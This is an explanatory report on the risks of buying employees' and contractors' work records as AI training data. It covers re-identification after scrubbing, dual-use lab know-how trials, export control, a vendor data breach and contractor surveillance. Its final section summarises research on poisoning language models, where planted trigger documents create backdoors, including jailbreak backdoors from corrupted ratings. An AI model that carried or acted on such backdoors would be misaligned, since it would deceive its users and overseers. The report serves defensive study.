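Reviewers miss secrets that look like ordinary practice, and few people stay alert through hundreds of dull files. Reviewers also learn whatever they read, and the specialists best able to judge a coating procedure, for example, may work for competitors of the company that uses it. The buyer therefore needs to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a file, and should have reviewers sign confidentiality agreements.

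### How much scrubbing leaves behind

Scrubbing works best when a sensitive detail is separate from the useful part of the file. The coating temperatures are both sensitive and useful, so an editor can't simply remove them, and a model trained on invented replacements may learn settings that ruin panels.

Even personal details are hard to remove completely. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen scrubbing tools on invented transcripts by having a language model guess the missing details. It counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a detail such as a name or phone number, or enough other facts to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. On average, the model re-identified the person in 44% of texts that gave the details in standard form and 69% of texts that gave them in unusual forms. A tool can have high recall and still fail in this way, because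 some details are more revealing than others. For example, a tool that removes every mention of gender but leaves a date of birth has removed half the details, but the date of birth is the more revealing of the two.

A model that can search the web can sometimes identify people from text even after identifying details have been removed. Anthropic removed such details from 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, then published them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports that one earlier study matched 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects to named people, and that another identified 9 of 33 scientists. Wen and Li went through the whole collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The risk is evidently much higher for people whose work is public.

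Wen and Li tested whether models could identify people from interviews with the names removed. They generated 822 interviews from real people's public web pages, so they knew the correct answers. The strongest models, with web search, identified almost half of the people. The researchers then took a sample of interviews whose subjects had been identified and masked the names of places, organisations and the like. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. That figure would be lower for a typical factory worker, since everyone in the test had a public page and the sample excluded people the models had failed to identify.

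These results matter for trade secrets as well as privacy. If a rival can work out who wrote a scrubbed procedure, it can usually tell which company the settings came from, which gives it a good reason to trust those settings.

### What an audit can show

Suppose a buyer screens 100,000 files, of which 3,000 are confidential. The screen catches 95% of the confidential files and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

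| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Not confidential | 1,940 | 95,060 | 97,000 |
| Total | 4,790 | 95,210 | 100,000 |

About 60% of the flags are correct. Reviewers would need roughly 800 hours to check the flagged files at ten minutes each. If the screen wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless files, as the best general-purpose model did in Dobrovolskyi's test, it would produce more than 21,000 false alarms.

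The 150 confidential files that the screen misses make up 0.16% of the files that pass. An auditor who checks 300 passed files at random has about a 62% chance (0.9984³⁰⁰) of finding none of them, so the audit will probably come back clean despite them.

If 1% of the passed files were confidential, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of finding none, so a clean result lets the buyer be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean about 950 confidential files among the 95,210. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 150 confidential files, the auditor would have to check about 1,900 files.

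This assumes that the auditor recognises every confidential file. If the auditor recognises only half of them, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with twice as many confidential files, about 1,900. The 95% catch rate is also an assumption, and is probably too high for trade secrets. The buyer can improve its odds of finding confidential files by checking extra files from suppliers whose other submissions it rejected, as long as it excludes these from its estimate of the overall rate.

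### The record of the decision

For each file, the buyer should record the supplier's answers, the scanner's version and results, the reviewer's reasons, and any changes the editor made. The buyer should also store a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents) and a list of the datasets that received the file. If a developer gets a letter from the coating company, it can use this record to find the file and every dataset that includes it. A fingerprint matches only exact copies, so it would miss a retyped version of the same procedure.

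The record also shows what the buyer knew, which can help or hurt the buyer in court. If a reviewer noted a "confidential" footer and a manager accepted the file anyway, the coating company will want to use the record as evidence. This risk gives the buyer a reason to act on what reviewers find, but it should still record those findings.

### Invented companies and synthetic records

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by commissioning new work about fictional companies. OpenAI's instructions to contractors allowed fabricated examples if they realistically reflected how someone would respond at work, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*. An expert could write a curing procedure for an imaginary manufacturer, along with emails and test results from a month when its panels blistered.

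An invented file has a clear origin and no former employer's footer, but it is likely to be too tidy. An expert who invents a fault knows its cause from the start and will struggle to write the wrong guesses and half-finished tests that real engineers leave behind. Paying an expert to invent several months of such work would also be expensive.

Language models can produce synthetic records far more cheaply. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) describes an invented telecom company, PriGen, in which AI agents play the staff and one agent classifies the company's documents by sensitivity. But a model can write only from its training and its instructions. If neither covers how coating engineers diagnose blisters, the records it writes for a synthetic coating company won't contain that knowledge.

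Developers can get round this by giving the model real records to imitate, but that brings back the original problem. Wen and Li generated interviews that 30 evaluators could distinguish from real ones no better than chance. Although these interviews were entirely synthetic, models could still identify many of the people whose details had gone into them. Krčo and colleagues note that developers can mathematically limit how much each source record contributes to the generated text, but this makes the text less useful and requires many source documents.

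An expert can also reveal a secret in invented work, as the coating engineer would by giving an imaginary oven the old employer's temperatures. The buyer can reduce this risk by asking for a published source that the reviewer can check for every important number. The engineer would then have to leave out any setting without a published source, including some that the buyer wanted.

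## Recognising know-how that could help someone cause serious harm

A file can pass every check on ownership and confidentiality and still be unsafe to train on. For example, a laboratory that closes may have every right to sell its notebooks, even if they explain how to make a hazardous procedure work. Many trade secrets, however, are harmless. A buyer therefore has to check separately for dual-use know-how, or knowledge with ordinary uses that could also help someone cause serious harm.

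The owner's consent doesn't protect the people whom a weapon or cyberattack might hurt, because they have no part in the sale. Removing names from a laboratory notebook doesn't protect them either, because the procedure remains.

Know-how stops being a trade secret once it is published. It can still be dangerous, but a model that learns it from a purchased file probably adds little to what a malicious user could already find. A reviewer should therefore ask how far a file goes beyond public sources, as well as how much harm its contents could do.

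### Laboratory and chemical process know-how

Published methods leave out much of what makes them work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a post from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, defines tacit knowledge as skills and insights that people find difficult to document or teach. Some of it is muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, and some is spread across a team. The rest is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, such as why a reaction that worked last month now fails.

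Many people regard the scarcity of this knowledge as a barrier to building weapons. Someone without training who follows a published method is likely to fail without knowing why, and few of the people who could explain would want to help. Work records could weaken that barrier because experts write down their judgement there more often than anywhere else. A chemist who would never publish a list of failed batches will discuss each one with colleagues in a chat channel. Developers buy archives largely for records of such failures and how people recovered from them, so the laboratory records they most want for training may also be the most dangerous.

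Experts explain their judgement to each other in words all the time, so a model trained on their emails may learn some of it. The usual objection, that text conveys tacit knowledge poorly, is a good argument only about manual skills such as sterile technique, which nobody learns from an email and a model can't perform for its user.

Jia and colleagues argue that the barrier is also lower than it looks. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no document covers takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills. Brent and McKelvey similarly warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The Belfer Center at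 Harvard expects models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

If Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest route, private records would help less with it than one might expect, because textbooks and videos already teach basic skills. The records would help more with ambitious projects, where progress depends on diagnosing unfamiliar failures.

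### Trials with novices

The AI evaluation group METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers then had to find out whether such a model could help a novice do more in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, randomly assigning 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Without being taught how, the participants worked on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together stood in for the process of producing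 a virus.

In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059) and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

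The low completion rates made the trial much less informative than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. As a result of the shortfall, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence that models have no effect, though it counts against a very large effect from the models of that time.

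Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the view that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, traced many failures to the lack of a workable plan. For one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Success at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

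The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Even so, the reanalysis makes it risky to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

Models help novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes a question.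 Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The 4.16 estimate depends heavily on a few people, because ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several smaller trials. A laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence that models helped. In a pilot with ten people, the group with AI tended to do better, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. Another trial reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

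Evidence on newer models is still limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison is sensible because it tests what a new release adds to what people can already use. But the trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. In November 2026, Reflection was only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

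These trials compare people who have a model with people who have the internet or a different model, so none of them isolates the effect of private work records. To measure what an archive adds, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on the archive, and give each to a separate group of novices.

### Technical data under export control

Two sets of US rules restrict the transfer of technical information to foreigners. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover "technical data", which is information needed to design, develop, produce or operate defence articles. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology for developing, producing or using controlled items that often have civilian uses too. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both definitions depend on what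 the information is for, regardless of whether a person or a model produced it.

These rules can cover files that mention no weapon. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a training dataset may be technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of listed military systems or includes simulation results from controlled missions. The engineer's 12 pages might be technical data if the coating company cures panels for a military aircraft, but the same instructions for a garden chair would not be.

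ITAR and EAR both exclude information that is already public, but they define "public" differently. The ITAR exclusion covers information available through specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. The EAR exclusion is broader and includes information on websites that anyone can visit. A file from a company's internal drive will rarely qualify under either.

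A vendor can break export rules before anyone trains a model. Emailing a controlled drawing to a reviewer abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreign national in the United States can count as a "deemed export" even if that person has a lawful job there. Data vendors recruit reviewers all over the world, so they need to check whether a reviewer is allowed to see a file before assigning it. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use to limit who can see controlled information and to log access to it.

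#### Whether serving a model is an export

It is much less clear whether a developer exports controlled data by offering a model trained on it. Just Security argues that a model's answer is an export if it gives controlled information to a foreign user, and that the exporter is probably the developer, who decides who gets access. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. A model can also assemble controlled information from scattered public sources.

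On this view, the source of the training data doesn't decide whether an answer is controlled, but it may still matter to the developer's defence. A developer that trained only on public pages can argue that the model repeated published information. One that bought unpublished drawings from a defence contractor would find that argument much harder to make. That developer has a better case if its model never reveals the drawings, since no foreign user has received them. The outcome is less clear if a foreign customer downloads the model's weights, because the customer might later be able to extract the drawings from them.

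The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, worked with an ITAR expert to test models from four leading US developers. Every model answered plain questions with information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category of defence article. The researchers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct. They did not trace where the models had learned the information, so the test is not evidence that anyone trained on controlled files.

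In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off access for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the order 18 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

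That episode is a poor guide to training data. By Anthropic's account, as reported by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a way round the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, not about controlled files in the training set. But the order treated merely using a model as something export law could restrict, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a model answers a foreign user. If the government's broad reading prevailed, a developer might need a licence for a powerful model regardless of its training data.

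### Internal security documents and source code

Private code and network plans are more useful to attackers now that AI models can find serious flaws in software. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

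Finding a flaw is only part of an attacker's work. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the PHP flaws, said leading AI models had made it substantially easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack. Details also leaked before the planned announcement. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

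The PHP case should worry companies whose code is private, even though PHP's code is public and nobody had to leak it. The bug lasted about ten years in code that any programmer could read. Most private code has had far fewer readers, and its owners have relied partly on outsiders never seeing it. An outsider who gets a copy can now have a model read every line.

Network descriptions help attackers choose targets. InfoQ reports that website operators spent the day of the announcement working out whether they ran PHP. An attacker with a company's list of servers and software versions could have found out in seconds.

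For this material, the stored file is usually a bigger danger than a model trained on it, because an attacker looking for flaws needs the exact code and a model is unlikely to reproduce a whole repository. A model might still reveal a server's name or an administrator's password. The danger also fades as systems change, which is less true of laboratory know-how. A closed startup's network plan may describe machines that nobody runs any more. The startup's code can stay sensitive for longer if a customer still uses the product or another company has taken over the product.

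Owners can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own code. A buyer could make such a check a condition of purchase, provided someone still maintains the software and can install the fixes.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Developers have tested whether removing dangerous text before pretraining keeps a model from learning its contents. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on dangerous text.

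The University of Oxford (2025) reports that the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining on more than 300 million tokens, and calls the method over ten times more effective than earlier ones. Those earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since their developers cannot stop users from retraining them.

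Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They describe the models only as medium-sized. Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a much stronger one.

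Chen and colleagues also compared two filters, a small model they had fine-tuned to recognise harmful text and a larger model that followed written instructions. The larger model did slightly better on invented test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the invented documents differed too much from real ones. A buyer that tests its screening only on invented files could also misjudge how well it works on real ones.

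A newer method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, uses medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation, while preserving abilities in related fields. It balanced these two aims better than document filtering did. The method could suit work archives, where one hazardous paragraph may sit in a long, ordinary report. But the results may not carry over from medicine to weapons, or from small models to much larger ones.

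Filtering pretraining data does not stop a model from using dangerous material that it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Chen and colleagues did not test this or retraining. A developer therefore gains very little by filtering a laboratory's notebooks out of its pretraining data if it then puts them in a library the model can search or adds them during post-training.

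Outsiders know little about how widely developers filter hazardous knowledge from training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies could certainly do such filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

### Grading biological data by risk

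Developers who filter out dangerous data have had to define it themselves. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of two proposals on the subject, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave out data about viruses. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) adds that others can fine-tune a finished model on the omitted data if it is still on the web.

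*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Data at the lowest level would stay open, and each higher level would add controls on access. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful use of these models.

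The main burden would fall on legitimate researchers. In an outbreak, scientists need data on a new virus quickly, just when that data may be most sensitive. Pannu says that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where anyone can download it anonymously. Such a scheme would need a fast exception for emergencies, and governments would have to revise the levels as the science changes.

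The proposal covers scientific datasets, such as genetic sequences and measurements of what they do. It does not include a method for grading six years of a laboratory's chat messages. A buyer could still apply its central idea by grading an archive according to what a model might learn to do from it, rather than how confidential the owner considers it.

### Evidence of leaks from work records

There appears to be no published case in which dangerous know-how passed from an employee's or contractor's records into a model and then to a user. The Law Reform Institute found models that could produce data that was likely controlled, but did not establish how the models had learned it. The laboratory trials used general-purpose models, and no answer was traced to a private file. The PHP flaws were in public code.

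This absence is only mildly reassuring, because developers rarely disclose what they train on, and an outsider who received a dangerous answer would have trouble connecting it to a purchased archive. Large sales of such archives are also recent. A buyer mostly has to reason about how severe the harm could be and what a file adds to public knowledge, and should acknowledge that nobody has measured the risk.

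### A triage for purchased files

No published standard seems to cover how to identify dangerous know-how in work records. A workable process would begin with the supplier stating whether the material comes from a laboratory, a chemical plant, a defence project or a security team. Software would then flag files that might contain such know-how for a specialist. It should be set to flag too many files rather than too few, since missing one is far worse than wasting an hour of review. A general reviewer who finds something alarming should stop reading and pass the file to the specialist, without copying its contents into an email to ask for advice.

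| Material | Who reviews it | What the buyer refuses | What it keeps for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and chemical records | A specialist in biological or chemical safety | Unpublished help with a difficult step towards mass harm | Advanced troubleshooting with a clear medical or industrial use |
| Technical data | An export lawyer and an engineer, both legally allowed to see it | Files that need a licence the buyer does not have | Licensed files, for users whom the licence covers |
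| Security documents and code | A security engineer | Working passwords, current network plans and descriptions of unfixed flaws | Sensitive code whose owner has agreed and has fixed the known flaws |

The specialist should consider the worst plausible use of the file, how much it adds to public sources, and whether an editor could remove the hazardous part without ruining the rest. If the specialist can't decide and the worst outcome is mass casualties, the buyer should refuse the file, because no commercial benefit from one more archive would justify that risk. The buyer can be more lenient with less dangerous material, such as an old server diagram. Someone outside the purchasing team should make the final decision, since that team has an interest in completing the deal.

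A restricted model is one the developer offers only to users it has checked, such as hospitals or the maintainers of a particular program. The restriction works only if the files stay out of every other model's training data and searchable libraries. The developer also has to avoid training its general model on the restricted model's answers, which could carry the same know-how. It should never release the restricted model's weights.

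A folder of all the files that specialists refused as too dangerous would be the most attractive target in the company. The buyer should delete those files once its lawyers confirm that it may, and keep only a fingerprint of each one and the reason for refusing it.

Most files would pass quickly. If the coating procedure described an ordinary industrial finish, a chemical safety specialist would probably clear it in a few minutes, and the buyer would only have to settle who owns it. If the panels were for a military aircraft, the file would go to the export lawyer before any reviewer abroad could open it. The coating company's permission would not remove the need for an export licence.

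## Protecting the data while vendors and developers hold it

A file that passes every review may still sit on a data vendor's servers for months before a developer trains on it. The other material on those servers makes vendors attractive targets. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes Outlier, a platform run by the data vendor Scale AI where more than 900,000 freelancers do recorded tasks for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. The freelancers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to a company that verifies them.

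Vendors also know what their clients are planning, because developers have to describe the training data they order. A developer's instructions might show that its next model still can't reconcile two spreadsheets, and how it wants reviewers to mark an answer. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) points out that competing developers often rely on the same vendor, so one break-in can expose the secrets of all of them. A thief can sell the passports to fraudsters and the plans to rivals, or demand money from the vendor to keep both secret.

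### The Mercor breach of March 2026

The attack that reached Mercor began with third-party software. LiteLLM is a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. Its developers ran Trivy, a tool that scans code for security problems, in their automated process for publishing new versions. Attackers compromised Trivy on March 19, according to TechInformed. They apparently used credentials stolen in that attack to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages.

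LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC on March 24 and says that PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Anyone who installed either version also ran a hidden program that collected database passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The same campaign reached another package, Telnyx, on March 27, which some accounts mistakenly give as the date of the LiteLLM attack.

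According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and March 30 and downloaded data. Blocking the malicious software versions had not cancelled the credentials those versions had already stolen. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relays a report that the intruder used a stolen login for a virtual private network, which lets staff reach internal systems remotely.

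The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the gang's published samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, since researchers linked the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP.

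Contractors began suing on April 1. By April 4, Meta had paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI was investigating but had continued its projects. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's June 25 statement (2026) that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

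#### What Mercor has confirmed

| Matter | Mercor's account | Claims by attackers or plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | An intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no figure | About 4 terabytes, according to Lapsus$ |
| Contractors | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive information affected | More than 40,000 people, according to the first class action |
| Mercor's employees | No data affected | One suit alleges that employees' details were lost |
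| Clients | A "very limited" effect, because many work on their own platforms | Lapsus$ claims source code and database records, and its samples appear to include Slack messages |

The two accounts of the contractors' data differ less than they appear to, because 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million. The 4-terabyte figure is unconfirmed. Copying that much in six days would require an average speed of about 8 megabytes a second, which is possible on an ordinary office connection.

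Much less is known about the clients' secrets. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes training methods that the breach may have exposed, but no one has shown publicly that a particular developer's plans were taken. Mercor has told each customer what it found but has not published those findings. Its phrase "very limited" is only mildly reassuring, since a rival can learn a good deal from one project brief.

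Mercor's notice to people in Massachusetts refers to malware in LiteLLM's "widely used code scanning tool", but LiteLLM connects applications to AI models and doesn't scan code. The notice most likely confuses LiteLLM with Trivy, the code scanner through which the attackers reached LiteLLM. Mercor's public statement of the same day calls LiteLLM an open-source tool, so both documents almost certainly describe the same attack.

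#### The class actions

HR Dive counted at least four suits by contractors in the Northern District of California in April. A suit in Texas also names LiteLLM's maker and the compliance company Delve as defendants, according to ComplianceHub. The law firm Hausfeld filed another on April 21. Its *Mercor Data Breach* summarises the complaint, which alleges that Mercor kept recorded interviews, facial biometric data and other sensitive information together on one platform. Plaintiffs also object to how Mercor used the data before the breach, claiming, for example, that it trained AI systems on interview recordings without telling people clearly enough. Mercor denies wrongdoing and says it has no evidence that anyone has used the stolen data for fraud.

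These plaintiffs are all people whose own details may have leaked, but a company whose documents were on the same servers might never hear about the breach. Mercor notified individuals whose personal information the intruder had downloaded, and it shared other findings with its customers. If a similar breach at a vendor exposed the coating procedure, the coating company would be in neither group.

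### Screenshots of another employer's work

Vendors monitor contractors partly to check that they do the work they bill for. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, people who worked for Scale AI said that a program called Hubstaff could take screenshots of the websites they visited while working. Such a program can capture an employer's documents without anyone choosing to share them. For example, it could capture an oven schedule that the coating engineer glances at in another browser tab.

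A screenshot like that probably goes into a folder of attendance records, which the vendor doesn't screen because it isn't buying them as training data. A scanner that reads only text would find nothing in it anyway. If the vendor later gives a client its monitoring records, the schedule goes with them.

Recording a session within a single web page captures less of the screen but can still catch secrets. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny reports that DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of the whole session. If such a recording includes typed or pasted text, it may preserve a paragraph that a worker pasted into an answer and then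 deleted.

Scale AI rejects the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). But the contributors' consent does not cover their employers' documents.

### Scale AI v. Mercor

Someone with a legitimate login can also take a vendor's secrets. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*.

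Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said that Ling had old documents in a personal Google Drive, but that Mercor had never accessed them and had no interest in Scale's secrets. Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files, but Scale answered that this would destroy key evidence. Scale's objection was reasonable, and a company in Mercor's position would do better to have an outside lawyer hold the files, so that a court can read them but the company's staff can't.

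There is no public sign that the case has been decided. As of May 2026, Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), listed no coverage after the report on the filing. The parties may have settled privately or still be exchanging documents. Until a court rules, the case is evidence of what vendors consider valuable, but not of what Ling or Mercor did.

### Contributors who mean harm

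A contributor can also damage a model by planting bad examples in its training data (data poisoning). Some poisoned examples create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions measured how many planted documents it takes to poison a model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack worked if the finished model produced gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

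Planting 100 documents did not work reliably, but planting about 250 worked at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The planted documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger dataset gives no protection, and a contractor who submitted ten tasks a day could plant 250 in five working weeks. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be too much for one person to plant in a large model's training set.

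The researchers did not establish whether so few documents could plant something subtler than gibberish during pretraining, such as a habit of writing insecure code. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage. The result also may not hold for today's leading models, which probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, and post-training might weaken a backdoor planted earlier.

Data vendors mostly supply post-training data, where the evidence is more limited. In a smaller experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned existing chat models on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Ratings of a model's answers seem harder to poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found that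 an attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the ratings for the backdoor to carry over to the final model. One contractor could hardly corrupt that share on a large project, but might on a specialised project with twenty raters.

Simpler sabotage doesn't need a trigger. For example, a coating engineer with a grudge could raise one oven temperature by 30 degrees in an otherwise correct procedure, and a reviewer who didn't know coatings would probably approve it.

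Vendors may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier. Most buyers presumably just want the pay, but a saboteur could also buy an account and work under a name the vendor had already checked.

### Matching protections to failures

**Pinned software components** would have stopped the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Pinning a component makes the installer fetch one exact version, so a new release is never installed unnoticed. LiteLLM says its official packaged server was unaffected because it pins its components. Companies that installed the newest version during those hours were exposed, including some that used LiteLLM only because another program depended on it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and adopt them promptly.

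**Limited credentials** reduce what an attacker can do after getting in. A stolen key that opens one folder and expires after an hour exposes much less than an administrator's permanent key, which may open everything. Mercor says it now changes all its credentials regularly and has tightened its network controls. It also has a 24-hour intrusion monitoring service, which could detect an unusually large download. Limits on bulk downloads also reduce how much departing employees can take, though an executive who works on a customer's account will always be able to read some of that customer's documents.

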